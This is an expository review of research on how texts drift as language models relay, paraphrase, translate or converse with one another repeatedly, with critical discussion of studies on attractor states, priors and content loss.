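People lose parts of a story because they can't remember it all. A language model has the whole previous text in its context window and could copy it word for word, so its losses come mainly from the instruction, the length limit and its own tendencies. Some human biases, especially those that depend on memory, may therefore not carry over to models. Others apparently do, since Derex and colleagues note that language models show many of the same biases when summarizing the same material. Because models can copy text exactly, an accidental error can also last much longer than it would among people.

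Repeated calls to one model share a prior, which different people rarely do, so chains of a single model should converge more consistently than the messages about risk did. Pooling the output of several copies may cancel their random errors, but it won't remove a bias they all share.

Developers also train assistants to be helpful and moderate. When people retell a message, they tend to remove uncertainty, as Ghafouri and Ferrara note in their summary of earlier research, and they often make the message more negative. An assistant might instead soften an alarming message or add a caveat to a confident one. The human experiments are therefore a better guide to how chains drift than to which way a chain of models will drift.

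### Seven predictions

These predictions are for chains that repeat the same model and instruction, except where the prediction itself concerns a change in one of them.

1. **Different starts converge.** The source affects the chain once, while the model's expectations affect it at every hop. If the texts change substantially but readers can still easily tell which source each came from, the prediction is wrong. The sources should belong to one genre, since the red and blue fish show that different categories can have different endpoints. Researchers should also score content separately from wording, which may keep varying.

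2. **Extremes on both sides move inward.** A default between two extremes should pull on both, as it did with the wide and narrow fish. The prediction fails if hedged and assertive texts both become more assertive, for example, unless a separate measurement shows that the model's default is itself extremely assertive.

3. **Unexpected details go first, or typical ones replace them.** A model that rewrites a text should tend to choose what it finds probable, like the listener who hears "pear". The model's own probabilities can show in advance how surprising each detail is. If surprising details last as long as predictable ones of similar length and importance, this is wrong. Replacements are better evidence than losses.

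4. **Tighter bottlenecks and looser instructions speed the drift.** Both leave more of the output to the model. The evidence would count against this if chains of one-sentence summaries moved toward the default no faster than chains of full-length rewrites, or if free retelling moved no faster than close paraphrase. A direct summary of the same final length is a necessary control, as it was for the medical abstracts.

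5. **Endpoints differ between models.** Differently trained models should have different defaults, just as differently trained students ended with different fish. The prediction is wrong if several models with the same prompt end no further apart than repeated runs of one model, although they might still share a prior.

6. **A test of usefulness at each step preserves structure.** If the next model has to complete a task using the message, and the chain rejects messages that fail, then whatever the task needs should survive. The prediction is wrong if chains with such a test lose this content as fast as chains without one. It doesn't cover content that the task doesn't need, which may disappear even faster, like the less common word endings.

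7. **Returning to the source stops the drift.** When every model sees the original as well as the previous output, the theory says that any lean toward the prior should stop building up. Jagiello and Hills found that the original improved accuracy without clearly correcting the tone, but only one person in each chain saw it again. A proper test would supply it at every hop. A steady lean from the first hop onward would be compatible with the prediction, but a lean that kept growing would refute it.

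## What happens to a text that language models relay many times?

In *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (2023), Acerbi and Stubbersfield adapted the human retelling experiment to language models. They ran stories through chains of model calls and looked at what survived. The models favoured much of the same content as people do, including threats, social information and details that fit gender stereotypes, and they tended to keep negative information better than positive.

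### Where rewritten texts settle

Perez and colleagues ran 1,800 chains of fifty hops each. They used six models (two from OpenAI, two Llama 3 models from Meta and two from Mistral) and twenty human-written news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. Each chain had one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it.

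In one of the comments, from an argument about the Vietnam War, the writer tells someone that they are "no friend of mine" and calls them an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 rephrased the comment fifty times, the writer was still ending the friendship over the same accusations, but in the tone of a polite letter. The chain of texts inspired by the comment ended with an essay on authentic relationships, and the chain of continuations ended with a tribute to a dead friend.

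To compare such changes, Perez and colleagues scored every text for toxicity (a classifier's estimate of how likely it is to be rude or disrespectful), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score after fifty hops from its score at the start:

final = I + s × initial.

The slope s is the fraction of the initial difference between texts that survives. The attractor is the score that the line leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s), where I is the intercept, and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. The attractor is then 0.5, and its strength is 0.8. After fifty hops, a text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.3, and one that starts at 1 reaches 0.6. Another fifty hops would bring them to 0.46 and 0.52.

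Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but their method reports one whenever s is between −1 and 1, so even a slight loss of the initial differences is enough. The attractors' strengths are therefore more informative than their existence. Fitting a single line can also misplace the attractor. With both Llama models, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values, and the line's fixed point may lie between them, where few texts end up.

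Attractor strength was higher for continuing a text, the loosest task, than for rephrasing it, the tightest, by somewhere between 0.22 and 0.42. This is partly because a model that continues a text passes on only the continuation, so the original words are gone after the first step and each later model has to infer the subject from the latest continuation. Because the tasks differ in more than freedom, Perez and colleagues also asked Llama-3-8B to write new texts with changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction again grew with the freedom allowed, except for length, which a request for minor changes hardly restricts. Raising the temperature also strengthened attraction in the two more constrained tasks, but not in continuing, where the model already had a lot of freedom.

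Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and its scores quickly clustered near zero. Perez and colleagues suggest this is because almost everyone wants an assistant to avoid insults, while people disagree about how long or difficult a text should be. Post-training seemed to strengthen attraction for toxicity and weaken it for difficulty, which fits this explanation. But zero is the bottom of the scale, so no text could start below the attractor and rise toward it. The scores alone therefore don't show whether texts were pulled toward politeness or just steadily lost their insults.

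The first hop was often a poor guide to the rest. In chains that took inspiration from one of the texts, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after one hop but much more toxic after nine.

Some chains also got stuck in ways that have little to do with a model's usual writing. In one Mistral-7B chain, the text, which by then promoted an inclusive community for Chinese chess, went from 12 hashtags to 283 in one hop. By hop 45 it contained only hashtags with short descriptions. A model continuing a list of hashtags will naturally write more of them, so one odd output can determine everything after it.

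The endpoints differed between models at least for positivity, where Llama-3-8B settled lower than four of the other five models. The statistical comparison gives almost no information about length and difficulty, because its intervals for them are about as wide as they would be without any data. When Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B took turns, the chains often, but not always, settled between the two models' own endpoints.

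### A hundred relays of one news story

Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in the original Riverside library story, including three people, four dates, four percentages, two quotations and two hedges. They then checked which details remained as the story passed through a hundred hops, and repeated the whole chain a hundred times.

On average, about 9 of the 26 details survived all 100 hops. Two-thirds were gone after the first twenty hops, and little changed over the remaining eighty. If every hop had removed the same share, about 1%, 21 details would have remained after twenty hops.

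The name Riverside survived in every run, and sums of money and quantities usually did too. Dates survived 35% of the time and the vote count 30%. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges survived least often. Hedges had a half-life of one hop, meaning that about half were gone after a single summary. But the half-life is based on only two phrases, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", in one invented story.

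Among these 26 details, how important a detail was seems to have mattered more than how surprising it was. The name Riverside and the sum of $4.7 million lasted longest, though nothing about a library renovation makes them predictable. The model could copy them exactly, and a news summary needs them. This doesn't look much like drift toward what the model would have written anyway. But the experiment doesn't separate surprise from importance, so it can't rule out that surprise also matters.

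The losses probably stopped because the text had been reduced to what the instruction asked for, the important parts of the message. Little more than a place, a sum and a few other figures remained, so there was almost nothing left to cut. The stable text still depends on the source. A chain that started with a bridge repair in another city would presumably have settled on a short text about that bridge.

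### Why hedges vanish and strong claims soften

The ten texts about artificial sweeteners, each run through a hundred chains, lost far more of what distinguished them. All of them settled near 4.4 on the 10-point assertiveness scale, and their initial assertiveness made only a slight difference. Texts that began assertive averaged 4.54 at the end, and those that began hedged averaged 4.29.

The most assertive texts changed more than the most hedged ones, which Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret as a sign of an implicit norm against overclaiming. A simpler explanation is that the scores started between 2.4 and 7.2, so the most assertive texts were further from the endpoint of 4.4. The largest fall and the largest rise were each about nine-tenths of the distance from the starting extreme to the endpoint, as we would expect if the pull were equally strong on both sides.

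The same model strips hedges from a news story and makes overconfident texts milder. These results seem to conflict partly because the two studies measured different things. The library study checked whether particular hedges survived, while the sweetener study scored the tone of the whole text. A text can lose all its original hedges and still sound moderate. The final library text also has new hedges, such as "potential" budget overruns.

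Cutting modifiers also moves both kinds of text toward a plain statement. In the published assertive example, the claim itself changed, from replacing sugar with sweeteners dictates weight loss to people use sweeteners to help manage their weight. The second claim is true whether or not sweeteners work, so the text became milder without gaining any hedges.

The hedged example, with its added explanation about eating later in the day, instead calls the effect on weight inconclusive. The two final texts have a similar tone but would leave readers with different impressions of sweeteners. At least in these examples, the chains reduced differences in confidence more than differences in content.

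### Emotional posts

Except in two studies of viewpoints and political arguments, Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains began with social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. One set of posts had five versions, from a flat announcement to one that opens with "I'M SHAKING". Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

| Original post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 hops |
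|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Mild | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Moderate | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| Strong | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Extreme | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All of these posts lost intensity, but they didn't converge as the sweetener texts did. The strong post ended below the mild one, and the range narrowed only from 4.45 points to 2.59. If the model has a default level of emotion, it must be near the bottom of the scale, where a drop toward it is hard to distinguish from a simple loss of emotion. The instruction also changed the kind of text. The final version of the extreme post is a message telling someone that "the user" feels a mix of excitement and anxiety, and a report like this is bound to be calmer than the person's own announcement.

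When Ghafouri and Ferrara put all five posts into one text, with a different city in each, the gap between the most and least intense parts fell from 4.54 points to 1.29. The average intensity ended at 2.03, not significantly different from the 2.24 of the separate chains. A model that relays several voices at once seems to make them sound more alike, though it may also simply drop the most intense ones.

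The additions to the flat post are the clearest sign in these studies of a model filling gaps with its own expectations. The original mentions a position at a Seattle tech company and a last day at the old job on March 15. The published final version makes March 15 the start date of the new job. It also says that the user is in the "Immersion" phase of onboarding and is looking for housing in one of three named areas, close to the light rail. These details are plausible for someone who moves to Seattle for a tech job, but none of them is in the original. Since this is only one chain, a single call may have invented most of them and later calls may have copied them.

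Each post in another set expressed one of five emotions. After a hundred hops, the judge still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious, 94% of the angry ones as angry and 89% of the joyful ones as joyful. It classified only 32% of the hopeful posts as hopeful and most of the others as joyful. It classified 4% of the disgusted posts as disgusted, 61% as hopeful and 33% as anxious.

Ghafouri and Ferrara see this as evidence of a positivity bias. Some of the apparent bias may arise because the judge had to choose one of five emotions and couldn't answer "none". If a post has lost its disgust and merely reports a new job in Seattle, "hope" is probably the closest label. But the forced choice can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also rated each emotion separately, and the intensity of hope in the disgusted posts rose from 1.36 to 2.95 out of 5.

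The final call, which rewrote the message for a human reader, changed anxiety and anger more than a hundred hops for the earlier audience had. The share of anxious posts that still counted as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that still counted as angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. The same final call barely changed the number of details in the library story. A model apparently has different defaults for different readers, so a chain that has settled under one instruction can shift again when the instruction changes.

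### What readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each study through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Some read the original texts, and others read versions from the end of the chain.

People who read the original library story answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for people who read the relayed version. But two of the questions were about the number of jobs and the name of the dissenting councilman, which the relayed version omits. On the other two, its readers averaged 83%. They remembered what they had read about as well as the other group did, so their lower overall score came from the facts missing from the text.

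Readers noticed that something was missing from the relayed version. On a 7-point scale of whether they had enough information, they rated it 2.86 and the original 3.49. Their support for the renovation did not differ significantly between the two versions.

Readers preferred the relayed versions of the sweetener texts. Trust in the hedged text rose from 3.56 to 4.30, and trust in the assertive one rose from 3.19 to 4.36. This is not very surprising, since the researchers had deliberately made the originals extreme, and most ordinary prose would sound more trustworthy. More worryingly, the relayed version of the hedged text changed "scattered observations" to "recent research". Readers had no way to notice this because nobody saw both versions of a text. They rated the relayed version, with its unsupported additions, as more credible and more convincing, and they were more willing to share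 it.

Readers found the relayed emotional posts less genuine. The flat post's rating fell from 5.25 to 3.72, and the extreme post's fell from 6.02 to 4.74. These comparisons use one relayed version of each post, and the flat post's version is the odd message about housing near the light rail. Readers might have reacted differently to a more typical version.

### Chains of people, models and both

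These reader experiments don't show whether people would have relayed the texts any better. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models. Its dataset, TransTrace, contains 700 summary chains built from more than 200 paragraphs of news, medicine, law, science and Wikipedia. In some chains, five people took turns, and each wrote a summary of 50–60 words after seeing only the previous one. In others, a model wrote all five summaries.

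Acharjee and colleagues measured how much the meaning changed at each hop and how much of each summary did not follow from the original. For the second measure, another model estimates the probability that the original supports the summary. In their example, the source says SARS-CoV-2 causes COVID-19. A later version that attributes the disease to influenza viruses has a support probability of 0.10, so it scores 0.90 for unsupported content.

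Meaning changed more in human chains than in chains of Llama-3-8B or Mistral Saba, and people also added more unsupported content. Among the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was more prone to accumulating such content. Exact copying probably explains part of the models' advantage. The fixed length may also have helped, because every text is already 50–60 words long after the first summary, so a model can meet the request by repeating it almost word for word. A low rate of change per hop may partly mean that the later hops required little summarizing.

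The mixed chains had only two steps. When a person wrote the first summary and a model then summarized it, the result tended to preserve the meaning well, and Acharjee and colleagues suggest that models can improve on human summaries. But the model didn't have the original, so it could restore a missing fact only by guessing or drawing on its training. The result may have scored well because the model made the remaining facts clearer, or because the automatic measures give higher scores to model-written text.

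### Translation there and back

Translation is a useful contrast with summarizing because a translator is supposed to keep everything. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translate English texts of 100–200 words into another language and back 100 times. Each round trip is two hops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared individual claims in the resulting texts with the originals.

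Llama repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. After fifty, the bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. After a hundred, a small car received the money.

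The text remained a complete, fluent sentence about a vehicle, a rock and the number 50,000, but almost everything that connected them changed. It did not shrink to a few facts as the library story did, and nobody had asked the model to shorten or select anything. The switch from pounds to dollars could be drift toward the model's prior. The explosion is harder to explain that way, since explosions are hardly typical of stories about badly secured loads. Most of these changes look like translation errors that later rounds preserved or made worse.

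On news texts, factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French with either model. German and Dutch were close to French, and Chinese was worse. Mohamed and colleagues point to similarity with English, including the script, and to how much of each language was in the models' training data. Script alone can't be the reason, because Vietnamese also uses the Latin alphabet but did slightly worse than Chinese with Mistral. A language that the model handles badly adds more noise, which should speed up drift. These measurements show that texts moved away from the source faster in some languages, but not whether they moved toward anything in particular.

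Mohamed and colleagues expected that mixing two models in a chain would add distortion. Mixing added slightly more distortion with French, but with Thai the mixed chain did better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone. The quality of each model therefore seems to matter more than the mixing. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

### How much of this did the instruction cause?

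The main objection to Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments is that "share the important parts" is an instruction to shorten the text at every hop. The instruction could also explain much of the change in tone, since modifiers are rarely the important part of a message.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations in which language models stand in for groups of people, shows how much the prompt's wording matters. It reran a telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which fifteen GPT-3.5 agents pass on a message. The original prompt told the agents to do so "as accurately as possible". The replication ran a hundred chains with this phrase, a hundred without it, and a hundred with an instruction to make the message as inaccurate as possible.

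Without the request for accuracy, similarity to the source fell by about 0.011 more per hop, which would add up to roughly 0.16 over fifteen hops. The decline did not differ significantly from the one under the request for inaccuracy (p = 0.079), but this is far from showing that the two are the same. *The PIMMUR Principles* interprets the high fidelity in the original study as an artifact of its prompt. The same result is encouraging for anyone building a relay of models, because a few words about accuracy slowed the loss.

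The replication did not use Ghafouri and Ferrara's prompt, model or texts. It measured only the messages' distance from the source, so it doesn't show what they were changing toward. It shows that the instruction affects the speed of change, but not that the instruction determines the endpoint.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain by an instruction to shorten. Perez and colleagues found attraction, though weaker, even when they told models to rephrase a text without modifying its meaning. The lorry story changed under a request to translate, and a request for the important parts of a job announcement led to a housing search. These cases show that models change and add content without being asked, but the lorry story also shows that such changes don't always move a text toward the model's priors.

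The library story experiment lacks a control in which Gemini 3.0 Flash cuts the story to 50 words in one step. If that summary had the same nine details and the same tone as the end of the chain, the hundred hops would have added little beyond compression. It would also be useful to rerun the sweetener texts with an instruction to keep the author's level of confidence. If they still converged on 4.4, the evidence that the model pulls them there would be much stronger.

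### How the seven predictions fare

The predictions from the theory and the human experiments do unevenly well here.

| Prediction | Evidence from these chains |
|---|---|
| Different starts converge | Supported for confidence and toxicity, only partly for emotional intensity, and not for the facts of a story |
| Extremes on both sides move inward | Supported for confidence; emotional intensity only fell |
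| Unexpected details go first, or typical ones replace them | Mixed: arbitrary names and sums survived, but some final texts gained typical details |
| Tighter bottlenecks and looser instructions speed the drift | Supported for looser instructions; no clean test of the bottleneck |
| Endpoints differ between models | Supported for positivity |
| A test of usefulness preserves structure | Not tested |
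| Returning to the source stops the drift | Not tested |

The most important result is the split in the first row, where the library story lost three-quarters of its words but was still easy to identify. This counts against that prediction by the standard set for it, although a proper test would need several news stories. The sweetener texts all had the same subject from the start, so their convergence in how they sound is little evidence of whether texts on different subjects would merge.

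## Does a chain end where the model's prior says it should?

The sweetener texts settled near 4.4 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness. To call that number the model's prior, we would need to know how assertive the model is when it writes about sweeteners without a source. Researchers have tried this kind of comparison for numbers and simple judgments, where a prior is much easier to measure than in prose.

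### Measuring a prior with a chain

Zhu and Griffiths used the convergence theorem to measure GPT-4's prior. If a chain of Bayesian learners ends at their prior, the last answers in a chain of GPT-4 calls should be samples from GPT-4's prior. They call the method iterated in-context learning because GPT-4 responds to data in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

In the lifespan task, a program picks a man's current age at random and GPT-4 predicts the age he will live to. Suppose the man is 96 and GPT-4 answers 101. The program then draws a random age between 1 and 101, since someone could meet this man at any point in his life. If it draws 33, a fresh call to GPT-4 includes only that age, and GPT-4 might answer 79. The program then draws the next age from between 1 and 79. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains for 12 hops at a temperature of 1 and treated the final answers as GPT-4's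 prior.

A sampler's chain matches the prior in the long run in the earlier example, where men live to either 50 or 80 with equal probability. After an answer of 50, the next answer is 80 about 38% of the time. After an answer of 80, the program draws an age of 50 or less 62.5% of the time, and the sampler then answers 50 in 62% of those cases, so the next answer is 50 about 38% of the time. Because switches in either direction are equally likely, each answer appears half the time in the long run.

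The program generates the data at every hop using a formula the researchers chose. In a relay chain, the model both reads the previous text and writes the next one, so nothing guarantees that its texts relate to its beliefs in the way the theorem requires.

For causal strength, GPT-4 played a researcher studying whether a protein switches on a gene. The prompt gave results for 16 DNA fragments without the protein and 16 with it. The program used GPT-4's predictions about further fragments to calculate the strength of background causes, w₀, and of the protein, w₁. If either can switch the gene on, the chance that it is on in a fragment with the protein is 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁), or 79% for strengths of 0.3 and 0.7. The program used this formula to generate results for the next 16 fragments with the protein. The chains started from four combinations of 0.3 and 0.7 and had settled by the seventh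 hop, or by the eighth when the protein switched the gene off instead.

The new judgments that tested this endpoint used 8, 16 or 32 fragments per group. The table compares them with predictions from Bayesian models with three different priors. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prior | Correlation, gene switched on | Error, gene switched on | Correlation, gene switched off | Error, gene switched off |
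|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Few, strong causes | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Endpoint of the chains | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The endpoint's small lead over the flat prior may arise because the fragments in each prompt leave the prior little influence. The prior that favours a few strong causes did worst throughout. It comes from research on people, and its setting was estimated from human data, so its poor performance fits poorly with Zhu and Griffiths's conclusion that GPT-4's priors resemble human ones. They made that comparison by eye because they had access only to published plots of the human results.

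In plots for six everyday quantities, such as film lengths and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common values matched the human ones, but the distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of Pharaohs. People overestimate these reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4 gave more realistic answers. The lifespan chains converged after an estimated two hops, and the film earnings chains after an estimated 11 of the 12.

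### When a model gives its best guess

In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in a hundred more. By the end, most chains were near all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as a prior that matches people's, but a model that repeats the proportion it saw would produce the same pattern without having such a prior. The chains started at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, so if each start was equally common, such a model's chains would end near all heads about as often as near all tails.

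Cui and Yu distinguish a prior from an artifact by varying the chain's starting point, because a sampler should reach the same distribution from any start. GPT-4o-mini failed this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, with answers centred on half heads, as one would expect for a coin. Llama-3.1-70B also passed, but its answers leaned toward tails. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, resembled GPT-4o but avoided the opposite extreme, all heads. The same procedure therefore gives a believable prior for some models and an artifact for others. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so its coin result remains ambiguous.

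In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar endpoints from every start. Cui and Yu conclude that the models were making stochastic decisions, but a deterministic model can produce the same result. Suppose a model's prior is that men are equally likely to live to 50 or 80, and the model always gives the likelier answer for the age it is shown. It answers 50 for anyone aged 50 or under and 80 for anyone older. After an answer of 50, the program can only draw ages up to 50, so the chain stays there. After an answer of 80, the chain has a 62.5% chance of moving to 50 at each hop. Every chain therefore ends at 50, whatever its start, even though the prior gives 80 the same probability.

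A deterministic rule can also produce a plausible forecast. Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 a year for human-level AI, asked when superhuman AI would follow, and drew the year for the next prompt at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The chains ended at a median of 2042. They would have ended at about the same median if GPT-4 had always added nine or ten years to the year in the prompt.

Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model is sampling. Asking the same question many times would help show whether it is. For a man of 40, the sampler in the example would answer 50 in 62% of calls and 80 in the rest, while the best-guess model would answer 50 every time.

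### Rewriting a sentence many times

In free text, the states are whole sentences rather than numbers. Geng and colleagues imagine a transition matrix with a row and a column for every sentence a model might produce. With greedy decoding, each sentence has exactly one successor, so a chain over a finite number of sentences must eventually repeat one and then keep going round the same loop. In their experiments with the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news stories, chains usually entered a loop within a few hops.

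The matrix may contain several closed sets of sentences, which a chain cannot leave once it enters. If one source sentence leads to set A in 70% of runs and another leads there in 10%, the endpoints differ however long the chains are. Convergence requires a single closed set, and Geng and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. A faithful rewriter should have many closed sets, because it should never turn a sentence about a prologue into one about a lorry.

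Sampling allows more sentences to turn into one another. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of appearing, so in principle any sentence could become any other. But Geng and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which makes many changes impossible.

With this setting, chains of GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 104 to 163 different sentences in 500 hops, depending on the type of text, and kept returning to a core of about ten. Geng and colleagues estimated a transition matrix from the first half of each chain, but its stationary distribution predicted the second half less well than assuming that each sentence would be as common as it was in the first half. The wording had not settled even after 500 hops, so there was no stable endpoint to compare with a prior. The meaning may have settled much earlier, since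 their count treats even a minor variant as a new sentence.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found much more regular behavior when they had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. They also tested some of the models in Chinese. The paraphrases tended to fall into a two-step cycle, with each text resembling the one from two rounds earlier. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini started with a sentence saying that the filibuster stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, the filibuster was a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority. In the eighth it was a "protection" against "overpowering" them, and in the ninth it was a safeguard against domination again.

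Their measure of this is

τ = 1 − average d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where d is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. For English sentences, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A text that stopped changing altogether would score 1, so a high τ doesn't prove that there is a cycle. Better evidence comes from comparing every pair of rounds, which shows that the odd-numbered texts form one group and the even-numbered texts another.

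Much of the difference from Geng and colleagues' results probably comes from the method of selecting outputs. Wang and colleagues generated ten paraphrases at each round and kept the most probable, which is close to greedy decoding. They also counted near-repeats, while Geng and colleagues counted only exact ones.

Wang and colleagues think the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that a text is usually a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase. As the rounds went on, the next text became easier for models to predict and the previous one easier to reconstruct. Other reversible tasks produced similar cycles, with τ at 0.87 for translating a text into another language and back, and 0.86 for polishing a text.

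The cycles also persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts, or alternated between four models. Other models' paraphrases also became increasingly predictable to Llama-3-8B, which suggests that the models share some tendencies in wording. But all these cycles kept the subject of the source. The filibuster sentence, for example, lost its steamroller metaphor but was still about the filibuster. At most, the endpoint reflects how a model tends to word a given claim, which is a much narrower prior than what it would write with no source.

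### Two copies in conversation

Conversations between two copies of a model, with no assigned subject, come closer to removing the source. They may show what a model drifts toward when nothing constrains it, but they aren't relay chains, because each copy sees the whole conversation and early remarks can influence later ones directly.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4, given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation across 200 conversations, and one transcript contained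 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not intentionally trained for it.

When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before reaching the spiritual state. That state therefore seems to depend partly on making two assistants continue after they have finished. This can't be the whole explanation, because the state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave Opus 4 a specific task or role.

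In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander attributes Claude's drift toward a spiritual tone to a bias that is too small to notice in an ordinary answer but accumulates over many turns. Suppose each reply keeps a fraction λ of the previous message's spiritual tone and adds a small amount b. The tone then approaches b / (1 − λ). If b is 0.1 and λ is 0.98, it approaches 5, fifty times the bias in a single reply.

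This is the same equation as the one for the fish chains, with 5 as the mean of the prior. A model that slowly approached an extreme default would therefore also show a tiny bias per reply. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the final transcripts. We would need to measure the default separately, for example by looking at what the model writes about when it has no partner.

In later measurements, the endpoint depended on the model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports five 60-message conversations for each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phases in the first half, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. A model assigned the phases from a list based on earlier accounts of the pattern, so it may have identified them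 too often.

Versions of Claude also differ in their most common topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, lists consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of the newer Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in circular discussion of being unable to conclude, which again suggests that the instruction to continue shapes the endpoint.

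GPT-5.2 tends toward engineering. In an example from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies work through versions of a "Growth Contract". Both still act as assistants even though there is no user, and each asks the other for personal details that neither has.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of each model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy arguing for and the other against. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where the conversations ended. They report that each model's conversations ended in a separate region, even when neither copy had a side to defend.

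Their separation score is weak evidence for this. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But the squared distance includes that spread, so the score is always above 1, and two models with the same distribution of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The differences in what the models wrote are more convincing. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, which agrees with Anthropic's tests of Haiku 4.5.

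When Ko and Geiping paired different models, their endpoints moved 24% closer together on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved most toward its partners. Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners began to comment on the conversation more. This resembles the theoretical result that the learner that responds least to its input has the most influence on a mixed chain. The size of the movement is uncertain because random variation in a model's own endpoint can look like movement toward its partner.

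A single model can also have several endpoints. Ko and Geiping cite Bricknell's *mapping llm attractor states* (2026), which found distinct clusters for DeepSeek-V3 that could be predicted from the starting conversations. A model may therefore have no single default that a long conversation would reveal, even when there is no source to preserve.

### The missing comparison

The conversation studies mostly treat the endpoint as the default, so they can't test whether the endpoint matches the default. Lopez-Sola and colleagues come closest to measuring the default independently. They gave six of their models a survey of beliefs about the world, both without a conversation and after one. Without a conversation, the models described the world as less safe and less alive than people do. Their scores rose after the conversations, as did their agreement that nature is conscious. At least for these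 beliefs, the conversations moved the models away from their default answers. But the survey didn't sample what the models would choose to write about.

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) compares a chain's endpoint with direct output, for numbers and short structured answers. For example, a model might describe a cat by its breed, coat, age and hours of sleep, then repeatedly replace one of these items while the others remain in the prompt. The paper proves that if the order of the items doesn't affect the model's probabilities, the long-run result matches a description written in one pass with the items in random order. In real language models, the order generally does affect the probabilities.

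The chain's endpoint sometimes differed greatly from the model's default output. When Llama-3.1-8B judged 64 proposed solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong, it was 79% accurate in one pass and 89% accurate with repeated replacement. The chain had moved away from the model's default answers toward correct ones. Both methods draw on the model's knowledge, so a mismatch between an endpoint and the default output doesn't by itself show that the chain failed to reach a prior.

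The nearest work on sentences is *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* by Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022). BERT is an older language model that fills in missing words and does not directly provide a distribution over whole sentences. Yamakoshi et al. show that a suitable chain has a unique stationary distribution and argue that its samples represent BERT's prior. Here too, the chain is used to measure the prior, so its endpoint can't also test whether chains reach the prior.

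None of these studies measured a model's prior for prose separately and compared it with where a long relay chain ended. Zhu and Griffiths made a similar comparison for causal judgments, with a modest result.

A small version of the missing experiment could use the sweetener texts. Researchers would ask Gemini 3.0 Flash, without giving it a source, to write several hundred short passages about sweeteners and weight, then score them on the same scale. The passages would need to match the relayed texts in length and intended audience, because a model's default depends on both. An average near 4.4 with a similar spread would support drift toward a prior, while an average of 7 would count strongly against it, at least for this definition of a prior.

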